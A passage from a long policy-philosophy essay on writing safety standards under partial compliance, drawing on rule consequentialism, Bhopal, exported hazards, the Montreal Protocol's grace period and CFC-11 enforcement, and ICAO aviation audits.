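A standard could therefore state each party's fair share, require more from those who can manage it when others default, and let them recover the difference. On a strict reading of Rawls, institutions may not demand the extra work at all. But Moen ends by treating fairness as one consideration to weigh against others, which leaves room for such a rule. Moen also thinks the full-compliance ideal can limit a policy but cannot be its target. People will game rules based on the ideal, and enforcing those rules can leave everyone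 worse off.

### Rules that are good only if everyone follows them

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory closest to a full-compliance standard. In its simplest form, an act is right if it complies with the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski explains Derek Parfit's "ideal world objection" that such rules can be disastrous when only some people follow them. For example, the world would be peaceful if everyone were a pacifist, but pacifists in a world with murderers cannot defend themselves or anyone else.

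Adding an exception for violent people does not solve the problem. Under full compliance nobody uses violence first, so the exception never applies. "Never use violence unless someone else does first, and then defend people" therefore has the same results as "never use violence unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can", and a theory that judges rules only by their results under full compliance gives no reason to choose the first over the second.

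Drafters can make the same mistake. Two versions of the estate agreement might both require 20 units from each company as long as the others comply. If any company defaults, the first version requires 30 units from each of the rest, while the second has a release clause that lets them all stop. Under full compliance, neither version results in any injuries. After two defaults, the first results in 10 injuries and the second in 100, so a drafter has to judge a release clause by what happens when companies use it.

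Brad Hooker replies that we should judge rules by what would result if most people, not everyone, accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives a further reason. If everyone accepted the rules completely, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and bring little or no benefit, so the best code would not include them. Hooker suggests acceptance by 90 percent, which is close enough to everyone to keep the idea that moral rules are for all of us, but low enough that the code needs rules for dealing with wrongdoers. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2008), he and Guy Fletcher concede that these reasons do not require exactly 90 percent.

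Hooker's code also includes a duty to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. Both this duty and the general duty to help others can require more than a person's full-compliance share, up to a limit on their total sacrifice over a lifetime. This position is closer to Finley's than to Murphy's. Hooker and Fletcher admit that the limit is vague, and Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, asks whether the disaster clause is also vague. A standard with such a clause would need to specify whether 40 injuries are enough to trigger it.

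Ridge prefers to average a code's results over every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher object that one extreme result can distort the average. Suppose a code scores 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at both 50 percent and 1 percent acceptance. It averages 101, so it beats a code that scores 100 at all three levels.

Podgorski thinks none of these repairs fixes the underlying problem. A compliance percentage does not show who the defectors are. If a tenth of the population rejects a rule that the richest tenth should give away half their income, it matters a great deal whether they are the richest tenth or the poorest. More fundamentally, Podgorski argues that we should not decide what one person ought to do by looking at a world where other people behave differently than they actually do. Suppose one device will bring endless benefits if everyone does a jumping jack at noon, while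 another will destroy the universe if anyone does one and others don't. It would be wonderful for everyone to follow the rule "do a jumping jack at noon", but terrible for one person to follow it when others don't. Hooker's version has the same problem if the devices respond to 90 percent compliance instead.

A government choosing a standard can avoid much of this by using its own forecast of who will comply. It should test the tank rule assuming that the four plants it expects to defy it will do so, because a test that assumes nine plants in ten comply could miss the harm. It should not write a separate instruction for every level of compliance, because, as Hooker and Fletcher point out, such detailed codes are hard to learn. A standard with two or three levels would probably be enough.

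### Caney's six responses

Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, starts from a point of logic. If a theory of justice gives everyone the protection they deserve, shares out the burdens fairly and asks for no more than is necessary, then any default must leave a shortfall somewhere. Either the victims get less protection or somebody does more than a fair share. Caney lists six ways to respond:

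| Response | In climate policy | On the estate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Accept more warming than the Paris Agreement's "well below 2°C" | Accept 40 injuries |
| Reallocate responsibility | States that have met their targets cut emissions further | The three companies remove 30 units each |
| Shift burdens to third parties | Build a hydroelectric dam that displaces indigenous people | Move some gas to a depot beside another village |
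| Let victims shift burdens to non-compliers | A poor farmer takes low-carbon technology without permission | Residents blockade the idle companies |
| Compromise other moral ideals | Flood a valley of great natural value for hydropower | Fell an ancient wood to make room for barriers |
| Change the incentives | Subsidise clean technology so that firms switch to it | Persuade buyers to avoid the idle companies |

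The example of the farmer comes from *Non-Ideal Climate Justice* (Brandstedt 2017), a review of this debate. Caney does not think any one response is right for everyone. Telling a villager in Bangladesh to cut emissions further would be implausible, but telling a wealthy American to do so may be right.

He also warns against judging a response only by its effect on the climate. Governments promoted biofuels to replace fossil fuels, for instance, but some feared that turning American corn into fuel had raised food prices. Lowering the target also carries risks, since more warming threatens people's health, food and homes.

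Taking up the slack can change how many people comply. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people tempted to default will find it easier if they know others will make up the difference. Brandstedt adds that the extra burden may exhaust the compliers' motivation, so that they stop doing even their original share. But Brandstedt cites Aaron Maltais, who thinks powerful states should act first and alone because their costly early steps can make an effective agreement politically possible. On the estate, a promise to cover any shortfall might tempt a third company to default. The three would be safer making that promise if they could recover their costs from whoever caused the shortfall.

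### When "I will if you will" gives assurance

Some people will contribute only if the others do, because their contribution would otherwise be wasted. Suppose the estate needs one continuous wall, and each company must build a fifth of it for $4 million. A complete wall would save each company $6 million in damages, but a wall with a gap would save nothing. A company gains $2 million if all five build and loses $4 million if it builds and any other doesn't. It should therefore build only if the chance that the other four all build is above two thirds. If it is 90 percent sure of each of them, and their decisions are independent, that chance is only 66 percent (0.9⁴), so it should hold back, and the wall may not be built even if all five companies want it.

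A conditional promise solves this. Each company could pay $4 million into an account that returns the money unless all five pay, so no company risks building alone. The account gives them the kind of assurance that Rawls expected from penalties.

If each of the five companies promises to pay only after the other four have paid, none of them can pay first. Instead, they need to promise that they will all pay as soon as all five have signed.

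Finley's example helps distinguish an honest condition from an excuse. A poisoned man needs an antidote made from two ingredients. Smith has one and refuses to give it up because he likes its colour. Jones has the other, rushes over with it and pleads with Smith. The man dies, but Jones is not to blame. If neither had been willing to help, both would have been responsible for the death, although neither could have prevented it alone. Someone who says "I will if you will" should therefore be ready to act at once and try to persuade the others.

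On the original estate, each unit a company removes protects somebody whatever the others do, so the company cannot say its contribution would be wasted. Brandstedt reports that some states have claimed that others' failures release them from their own climate duties, and finds this implausible. Cutting emissions does some good even if other states don't cut theirs, unless the cuts lead those states to emit more.

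A company might instead threaten to remove its detectors if its rivals do not install theirs. States enforce trade agreements similarly, by threatening to raise tariffs. But a tariff hurts the state that cheated, while removing detectors mainly hurts the residents. A careful company that wants to punish its rivals should withhold something else, such as contracts or shared facilities.

Anyone judging a conditional clause can ask whether the contribution would be useless alone, whether the others know exactly what would satisfy the condition, and how much of the duty the clause cancels if they fail. On the estate, a clause that cancelled all 20 units because one rival removed only 15 would be an excuse. The same questions apply to clauses in some AI companies' safety frameworks that loosen a company's own duties when its rivals are less careful.

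### When restraint helps the non-complier

Compliers can't always reduce the harm by doing more, though the argument about slack assumes they can. Sometimes their restraint makes the non-compliers more dangerous. The pacifist is an extreme case, since refusing to fight makes things easier for the murderer. In the invented region, the six careful plants prevented 5.4 leaks per decade, but the orders they lost caused 8 more at the other four plants, or about 1.5 new leaks for every one prevented.

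Suppose something similar happens on the estate. Each unit the three careful companies remove raises their prices and shifts orders to the two idle ones, which adds r units there. If r is 0.5, removing 20 units each takes away 60 and adds 30, for a net reduction of 30. Removing 30 each gives a net reduction of 45, so taking up the slack still helps. If r is 1.5, removing 20 each takes away 60 and adds 90, which leaves the town 30 units worse off than if the careful companies had done nothing. Removing 30 each leaves it 45 units worse off.

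When r is above 1, the residents still have a claim to protection. The careful companies should meet it, as in Caney's sixth response, by spending the money on keeping orders from moving or on selling the idle companies equipment at a discount, rather than on further precautions.

If nothing stops the orders from moving, it is harder to say whether the three should drop their own precautions. Dropping them would reduce the total number of injuries, but a company that switched off its detectors would injure people near its own tanks to spare a larger number near its rivals'. Act consequentialists would accept this. Anyone who thinks that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help has a reason to refuse, even though more people will be hurt. The case of the pacifist suggests a limit for those who would drop precautions. The murderer's violence justifies only as much force as it takes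 to protect people. Similarly, the companies could drop only the precautions that drive orders away, and only while those orders would go to more dangerous plants.

A company saves money by concluding that r is above 1, so someone with no stake in the answer should estimate r, using records of which orders moved and how much risk they added. As long as r is below 1, a company's precautions still make the town safer. Companies often complain that their restraint helps careless rivals, but if that is true, it shows only that r is above zero.

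## Whether weaker jurisdictions may be held to a lower standard

The five companies on the estate answered to one government, and all of them could afford the equipment. An international standard also has to apply in countries with little money and few inspectors. Their governments may ask to follow a weaker version, and foreign companies operating there may want to follow it too.

*Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) describes a typical case. Amatex, an asbestos firm in Pennsylvania, closed its American factories and opened two just across the border in Mexico, which had no rules to protect workers from asbestos. Nobody measured the dust in the new factories, the workers had no respirators, and the company told them nothing about the danger. Asbestos waste clung to the fence and the dirt road behind the factories, where children walked to school.

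### One standard everywhere

Asbestos does the same damage to lungs in Mexico as in the United States, and a Mexican worker's life is worth as much as an American's. Shrader-Frechette grants that our fellow citizens have a prior claim to our help but does not accept that it is the only one.

A lower standard can also reward bad government. Suppose one country trains inspectors and a similar neighbour spends the money on a palace. If the neighbour's lack of inspectors then qualifies it for a weaker rule, it gets cheaper factories and perhaps the first country's investors.

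A weak rule in one place also gives dangerous businesses somewhere to go. An American company offered the president of Sierra Leone up to $25 million to let it dump millions of tons of toxic waste there. Guinea-Bissau received an offer worth four times its national product, according to *A Dirty Dilemma* (Lipman, 2002).

### Different standards for different countries

Poor countries may have better uses for their money than meeting an international safety standard. Suppose a country can spend $10 million a year either on safer chemical tanks, which would prevent 10 deaths, or on rural clinics, which would prevent 20. A rich country would pay for both. If the standard forces the poor country to buy the tanks, 10 more people die than if it had funded the clinics.

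Rich countries once made such choices themselves. While Americans were building the transcontinental railroad, up to three workers in every thousand died each year. The American Prospect points out that public concern about health and the environment tends to grow with income. The same tank also takes a larger share of a poor country's budget. In the economic models described earlier, the best standard is lower where a government cannot pay for inspections or its inspectors take bribes.

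Many poor countries also had no part in writing the rules. May's argument that members of a cooperative scheme can hold one another to its terms has less force against these countries. They still have a duty not to poison people, but they can fairly question whether the rules are a sensible way to avoid that.

Shrader-Frechette doubts that the people at risk usually get the benefits. Makers of pesticides banned in the United States defended exporting them as a way to feed the hungry, but 50 to 70 percent of the pesticides used in poor countries were applied to crops for export. She also doubts that workers consent to the danger, since many know little about it and have no other job to go to. That is a good reason to inform and protect them, but a weaker reason to close the factory, because they would lose the only job they have.

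### Shue on exported hazards

Henry Shue argued in "Exporting Hazards" (1981) that a company like Amatex does wrong even if the host government permits everything it does. The argument, much of which Shrader-Frechette reports, goes roughly like this:

1. A company may do as it likes as long as it does not harm others.
2. Leaving out safety measures to save money harms workers, and no institution has a right to inflict harm for that reason.
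3. The harm is grave. It damages workers' bodies, threatens their lives, cannot be reversed and is likely to happen. Workers also cannot detect it in time, because they rarely see a doctor, or predict it, because their employer keeps the technical information. The company could avoid both of these problems.
4. The host government's permission is no excuse, because poor countries compete for foreign investment and none of them can be expected to impose strict rules alone.
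5. The company must therefore stop exporting the hazard.

Shrader-Frechette objects that the second step proves too much. American regulators also let companies trade some safety for lower costs. They typically required safer technology only if the public's annual risk of death would otherwise rise by more than one in a million, and they allowed workers about ten times that risk. If any added risk counts as harm, no factory could operate anywhere. Shue's third step helps answer this objection, because a hidden and probable threat to life is very different from a risk of one in a million. But someone has to set a threshold between these extremes, and a poor country might reasonably set it higher than a rich one.

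She also objects to the fourth step, because a government owes its citizens protection in a way that a company does not, and because careless companies could act with impunity if companies had the main responsibility. If only one company pays for safety, it may also lose business to rivals. She therefore places much of the duty on citizens of rich countries, who can make unsafe technology unprofitable and who have enjoyed the cheaper goods. The World Bank has disputed the premise about competition, arguing that multinational firms often find it cheaper to use the same technology everywhere.

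These objections do not excuse Amatex. Workers can have a claim against their government for failing to protect them and another against the company for injuring them. A company that cites competition as a defense should also have to show that respirators would put it out of business, not just reduce its profits.

### Donaldson's test for companies abroad

Thomas Donaldson, a philosopher of business, proposed an "ethical algorithm" in 1985 for managers who find that a host country allows something their own country would not. It has three steps:

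1. Ask why the host country considers the practice acceptable.
2. If the reason is its level of economic development, ask whether people in the home country would accept the practice if their own country were equally poor. If they would, the company may go ahead.
3. If the reason has nothing to do with development, the company may go ahead only if it could not do business there otherwise and the practice does not clearly violate a basic right.

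Suppose a factory's wastewater would warm a river and kill the trout. Germans may prefer to keep the trout, while people in Chad may reasonably prefer the factory's output. The second step would let a German company follow the local rule in Chad. A ban on hiring women that rested on custom would fall under the third step and fail because it is discriminatory.

The second step is weak because managers have to guess what their compatriots would accept if they were poor, and their company saves money if they guess that people would accept more danger. If they look to history, they will find that Americans once tolerated the railroad deaths. The question should therefore be what people would accept if they were poor but knew what we now know about the danger. The second step also needs a minimum that applies however poor the country is. Donaldson's *Moral Minimums for Multinationals* sets out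 standards that could serve as this minimum, on matters such as subsistence, education and free speech. For safety standards, the most important minimum would be physical security.

### Bhopal and its sister plant

On 3 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical. The leak killed as many as 3,000 people and injured thousands more, according to *Exportation of Risk* (Murphy-Medley, 2001). Estimates that include later deaths are much higher. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the Indian firm that ran the plant. Union Carbide had supplied the basic design, supervised the engineering and set the operating procedures. It also made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia.

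The Bhopal plant had refrigeration to keep its liquid methyl isocyanate cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what got through, and a curtain of water to catch the rest. None of them stopped the leak on the night of the disaster. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) cites Broughton's conclusion that Bhopal's safety equipment and procedures were well below the standard at the plant in Institute, West Virginia.

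Campaigners for the victims give more detailed comparisons in *It can't happen here!* and Sathyu's *Double standards of safety*. Murphy-Medley's study, a teaching case with partly fictional scenarios, also describes a difference in monitoring.

| | Institute | Bhopal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber | Up to 60,000 pounds an hour | Up to 21,000 pounds an hour, and not running | *It can't happen here!* |
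| Flare | Always on | Out of service for a month | *It can't happen here!* |
| Monitoring | Computerised data loggers | No computerised loggers | Murphy-Medley |
| Construction | Stainless steel | Ordinary steel, very large storage tanks, about $8 million cheaper | Sathyu |

Nobody disputes that water got into a storage tank and set off the reaction. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blame neglected maintenance and untrained staff. The plant had been losing money and cut its workforce heavily. Union Carbide also argued in the American courts that its Indian subsidiary ran the plant, but Murphy-Medley writes that the parent had to approve all major decisions, including the budget.

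Indian authorities also contributed. Government inspectors kept approving the plant, the state government overruled local officials who objected to making the chemical there, and crowded settlements grew up around the site. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities* holds the company, the national government and the state government accountable.

Shue's argument fits the equipment that was out of service at Bhopal. A large leak would be deadly and irreversible, and the neighbours could not have foreseen it because the company had not explained the danger to them. The argument fits less well on probability, because asbestos dust harms workers steadily, whereas a catastrophic leak is unlikely in any one year at a well-run plant. Bhopal was not well run, but a company following Shue's list could have persuaded itself that the danger was too remote to count. For disasters, the list should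 include harms that are unlikely but enormous.

Under Donaldson's test, the lack of computerised loggers might be acceptable, since Americans as poor as Indians then were might have accepted gauges that staff read by hand. It is hard to believe they would have accepted tons of poison stored with the refrigeration off. The test may not apply to the flare, because *It can't happen here!* quotes a finding that leaving it off violated Indian air pollution rules. If so, India had not permitted the practice.

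Institute may not have been safe enough to serve as the standard. *The Crime of Union Carbide* recounts that after the disaster, the company's vice-president for safety pointed to the plant's eighteen-year record. But a similar leak soon followed at Institute, according to Tara Jones's *Corporate Killing*, and Tyabji (2012) notes in *Hazard Concerns* that the plant went on storing the chemical until 2011 despite several accidents. The standard used at home may therefore be too weak, and it may protect people even less abroad, because Bhopal had dense settlements at the plant's edge and no emergency plan for them. A place with few inspectors and ambulances may need stricter equipment rules than a richer one, or a ban on storing so much of the chemical.

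Penalties differed as well. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, a few thousand dollars per affected family, without accepting liability, according to Scientific American's *26 Years after Bhopal*. More than 25 years after the leak, an Indian court sentenced seven former executives of the subsidiary to two years in jail for negligence, the Center for Public Integrity reported. A company that expects to pay less for a death in one country has less reason to prevent deaths there, even if the written standard is the same.

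### Outlaw states, burdened societies and assistance

Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* offers a way to decide which countries to help and which to pressure. Outlaw states refuse to follow reasonable international rules, for example by waging war for gain or violating human rights at home. Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, skills and often the technology and money to govern themselves well. Rawls thinks well-ordered peoples may publicly criticise outlaw states, deny them economic help, exclude them from profitable cooperation and, in grave cases, use force against them. He thinks well-ordered peoples also have a duty to assist burdened societies.

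Rawls gives three guidelines for this assistance. It need not make a society rich, since a poor society can be well governed. It should not consist only of money, because he thinks a society's political culture matters most and there is no easy way to change it. And it should enable the society to manage its own affairs, at which point the duty ends.

Rawls had whole political systems in mind, but a country may be too burdened to meet one clause of a safety standard and simply unwilling to meet another. India had engineers, courts and laws in 1984, and its inspectors visited the plant, so a grant for new equipment would not have changed the inspectors' readiness to approve it. Many critics also think Rawls blames poverty too much on local culture and too little on how richer countries have treated poorer ones.

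The guidelines are still useful for planning help, because they ask what a country lacks and when it will be able to do without the help:

| What is missing | Assistance | When it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Money for equipment | Grants or cheap loans, paid as the equipment goes in | Plants can replace it from their own income |
| Inspectors | Foreign inspectors who train local ones on joint visits | Both reach the same findings when they inspect separately |
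| Laboratories | A testing centre that several countries share | Perhaps never, if the countries help to run it and can pay their share |
| Time | A later deadline, with cheap precautions in the meantime | On the agreed date |

Extra time helps a country only if it uses that time to acquire what it lacks. A country with no inspectors that gets ten more years but no other help will probably still have none at the end.

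Rawls says little about how a burdened society should itself move towards justice. *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice* proposes choosing reforms with the worst-off person in mind. In a city like Bhopal, this would mean starting with the families living beside the chemical tanks, even if a new national agency would impress foreign donors more.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

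The Rio Declaration of 1992 includes the environmental law principle that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities." Every state has a duty to protect the environment, but developed countries accept a special responsibility because they have put more pressure on it and have more money and technology.

Shue gives three reasons for such an arrangement in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999). Those who gained by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens until the advantage is gone. Those with the most resources should contribute the most to a shared effort. And nobody should have to give up the minimum for a decent life while others have far more than enough.

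Shue's first principle can require more of rich countries than Rawls's duty of assistance, which ends once a society can govern itself. Under Shue's principle, a rich country could still owe compensation to a well-governed neighbour that it had harmed.

Some treaties give poorer members more time to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did with its grace period. The 1992 UN climate convention goes further. It states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide money and technology. It also listed which countries counted as developed, but the list became outdated as some unlisted countries grew rich. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the principle that obligations can differ between countries, but tied it to different national circumstances.

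Letting some states meet a lower standard is easier to defend for greenhouse gases than for a dangerous virus. If one country cuts its emissions late, another can make up the difference by cutting more. But in the earlier example of five laboratories, even perfect safety at four left nearly all the danger in place, because it came from the fifth. Where a single failure could harm everyone, states can pay different amounts, but letting some run much greater risks defeats the purpose of the standard.

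### When the harm crosses a border

Whether a lower standard is acceptable depends partly on whether the people at risk had a say. A government's consent is poor evidence that they did, since some governments agreed to let foreign companies dump toxic waste in their countries. By 1984 half a dozen American laws required exporters of certain hazardous products to notify the importing government or get its consent, but the Multinational Monitor (1984) called such measures only a partial answer for developing countries. A notice is of little use to a ministry with nobody who can assess it, or to villagers who never see it.

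It also matters whether the lower standard is temporary. A country that cannot afford safe tanks this year may be able to in ten. If the exemption has no end date, companies will build cheap plants that last for decades, then lobby to keep the exemption. A country that could comply but prefers not to has no claim to a concession on grounds of poverty.

But where the harm falls matters most, because the argument for local choice assumes that the people who accept a risk also benefit from it. This is often untrue even inside one country, as it was in Bhopal. It is entirely untrue of people across a border who have no vote in the country that creates the risk and get none of the benefits.

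Suppose the country choosing between tanks and clinics has its plant near a border, so that 8 of the 10 people the tanks would save live in a rich neighbouring country. The clinics are now even more attractive to the poor country, since they would save 20 of its citizens and the tanks only 2. But the eight foreigners get no clinic in return for the risk, so their government can object to the plant in a way it could not if all the harm stayed in the poor country.

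If the rich neighbour demands the tanks and pays nothing, the poor country gives up 20 lives at home to save 10, most of them abroad. If the neighbour pays the $10 million, the poor country can have both the tanks and the clinics, saving all 30 lives. The neighbour therefore has a duty to pay if it insists on the higher standard. Its own citizens would get most of the benefit, and Shue's second and third principles also support this duty.

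The neighbour's duty to pay is limited because the plant's owners create the danger and should pay first. If the owners can afford $4 million, the neighbour owes the other $6 million. The eight people at risk do not lose their claim to safety if their government refuses to pay, since they did not choose to be endangered by a poorer neighbour or to have a stingy government. If nobody will buy the tanks, they can still demand that the plant close, but their government would then be asking a poorer country to give up jobs and revenue that a modest payment could have saved.

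Rich states also have a practical reason to pay. Shue, writing in 1994 about whether rich countries may wait for poor ones to act, quotes the argument that poorer countries will take part in a global system of controls only if it transfers some resources. The neighbour should pay in stages, as the owners install the tanks. If the owners still don't install them once the money arrives, the country has become unwilling rather than unable, and the neighbour may stop paying and restrict imports from the plant.

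## Writing a standard in stages: ozone, aviation and medicines

When a rich country pays for its neighbour's tanks as the owners install them, the same standard applies on both sides of the border, but the poorer side is allowed to meet it later. Governments have agreed to similar terms, most famously in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Arrangements for aviation and medicines are looser. A state can fall short of the international standard indefinitely, but others may refuse its aircraft or ignore its approvals of medicines.

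### The ozone treaty's grace period

The Protocol requires each member to cut its production and consumption of harmful chemicals in steps, usually to zero. Its drafters gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for this delay if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and related gases per person per year, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. It had to be below that limit when the treaty took effect there, or at some later time before 1999.

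During the delay, consumption had to stay below the same 0.3 kilograms per person. The baseline for the later cuts was that limit or the country's average consumption from 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower. A baseline that lies in the future rewards countries for consuming more in the meantime. Suppose a country of 50 million people uses 5,000 tonnes a year when it joins. If it builds factories and reaches 12,000 tonnes by 1995, its cuts will start from 12,000. The limit stops this growth only at 15,000 tonnes. Anyone drafting a grace period would do better to measure the baseline before announcing the grace period.

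Rich members pay for much of the transition through the Multilateral Fund, which puts the duty of assistance into practice. Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the other members, who must meet to consider the matter before anyone can start non-compliance proceedings against it. This protects countries that are unable to comply and gives donors a reason to pay.

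It also means that donors can prolong the concession by giving too little. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41 to 57 percent. The Secretariat calls the support adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that some countries lack the staff to use money they already have. If many of them miss their next targets and cite the funding clause, the package was probably too small.

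Donors also have to choose when to pay. If they pay in advance, a country may accept the equipment and finish the projects without reducing its consumption. If they pay only for results, the money will go mainly to countries that could have managed alone, and the poorest will never apply. The Fund therefore pays for large plans in instalments, and it normally releases the next one after a check that the country met its earlier target.

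### Trade bans and breaches

A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and selling them to everyone else. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2019) therefore requires members to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members may still trade with a non-member that submits its data and keeps to all the limits, so the ban depends more on what a country does than on whether it signed. A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so it cannot avoid the ban by accepting only the easier limits.

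Under the bans, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. This discouraged production from moving to non-members the way orders had moved to the careless plants in the invented region.

Cases against members usually start in writing. Another member can complain, the Secretariat can notice a problem, or a country can report itself and explain why its best efforts were not enough. A committee of ten members then looks for what the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* calls an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the full membership. The committee may gather information inside a country only if invited by that country. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* begins with technical and financial help, followed by cautions and then the suspension of treaty rights, including rights to trade and funding.

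Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. Almost all members met their first HFC targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). These figures rely heavily on governments' own reports, so they omit any output that factories hide from their governments.

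### CFC-11 that nobody reported

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Governments reported that production for such uses had ended worldwide by 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly. But in 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. The increase was between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

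Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They combined frequent readings from stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, with computer models of how air carries the gas. From these, they estimated that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

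This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. A later paper, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, puts the share at around 60 percent. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries. MIT notes that the two stations can detect emissions only from eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula, and that the wider network also leaves large areas uncovered. Old foam could not explain the rise, because too little CFC-11 remained in it. Rigby thought new production was the most likely cause.

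Investigators on the ground reached a similar conclusion. UN Environment (2018) reported that by June 2018 the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had pointed to eight Chinese factories. That August, Chinese inspectors raided two production sites and destroyed 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. They also investigated 1,172 companies and found the chemical in some foam ingredients sold by ten of them, according to Cooling Post. Four companies using it illegally were punished.

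The CFC-11 from the two raids equalled about a day and a half of the extra emissions that Rigby and colleagues had measured. Inspectors who visited more than a thousand companies had therefore found very little of the illegal CFC-11, either because producers had already stopped or because they hid it well. A regulator with only those inspection results could not have known how large the problem was.

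The other members responded mildly. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* of 2018, they expressed "serious concern" and asked for more scientific work. They also ordered a review, involving the Multilateral Fund, of how to respond to illegal production. In *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, Climate Home News suggested that this could lead to financial penalties. At the 2019 meeting, members discussed whether blaming particular members was constructive, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Meanwhile, China trained local enforcement officers, and ten chemical producers offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, according to a document the Ozone Secretariat circulated to members.

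By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level, and the ozone layer's recovery does not seem to have been substantially delayed. Publicity, raids and rewards all came within about a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reducing the emissions evidently did not require suspending China's treaty rights, but it did require measurements independent of the Chinese government, because the official figures had shown no problem.

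The network still has gaps. In November 2026 members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of them intended for the global South. They also discussed a persistent difference between governments' reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the emissions scientists observe, but only encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

### Declaring differences in aviation

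Aviation lets states depart from individual standards instead of giving them a general grace period. Under Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to follow an international safety standard may keep its own rule if it notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards. The state does not have to be poor or set a date for complying, and it can keep the difference indefinitely. Other states must recognise its aircraft certificates and pilot licences if its requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum, but may refuse if they are weaker.

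This arrangement depends on states declaring their differences honestly, and a state that declares nothing looks the same as one that complies with everything. ICAO therefore audits them. Deneys (2026) explains that auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing and aerodromes, and that a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory result. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a world average of 69 percent in 2025. Its *USOAP Report 2022-2024* gives an average of 68.67 percent for that period, with accident investigation much lower at 56.05 percent.

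ICAO found the greatest weaknesses in fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. A government cannot create these functions by passing a law, so the pattern is consistent with some states complying only on paper. The score does not weight questions by how much they matter to safety, so two states can both score 90 percent when one has neglected its paperwork and the other has stopped inspecting aircraft.

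Scores can rise quickly. Nigeria's went from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Showing that flying became safer is harder. ICAO has published an analysis of its audits' effect on safety, but it runs the audits, so an independent study would be more convincing. Fatal accidents in any one country, like escapes from the five laboratories, are also too rare to show quickly whether safety has improved. A country with 100,000 flights a year and one fatal accident per million flights has a 74 percent chance of having no fatal accidents in three years, and would still have a 55 percent chance if the risk doubled.

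### Rating the state or the airline

Some governments add their own penalties. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a state with a failing authority may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a state's authority oversees. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the national carrier and a few others in 2009, and cleared the last of them in 2018.

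Rating the state puts pressure on the government that hires the inspectors, but also punishes careful airlines for their regulator's failings. If safe airlines start selling seats on foreign partners' aircraft to get around the restriction while the home authority stays weak, the pressure is on the wrong people. Rating each airline lets a careful one avoid the restriction. But foreign inspectors then do the local authority's work, perhaps indefinitely, and passengers on domestic routes may get no protection.

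ICAO warns in its *Safety Audit Results* that a serious concern about a state's oversight does not necessarily mean its airlines are deficient. In Indonesia, the EU restricted all of the country's airlines and then readmitted airlines one at a time, a method that puts some pressure on both the state and its airlines.

The effect of these restrictions on crashes is difficult to measure. A restricted airline may have fewer accidents only because it flies less, so researchers should count accidents per flight. They could compare airlines from states that narrowly failed a rating with those from states that narrowly passed, over enough years and countries to include a meaningful number of accidents. They should also include domestic flights, because an airline that cannot use its older aircraft abroad may move them to routes at home.

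### Relying on another regulator's work

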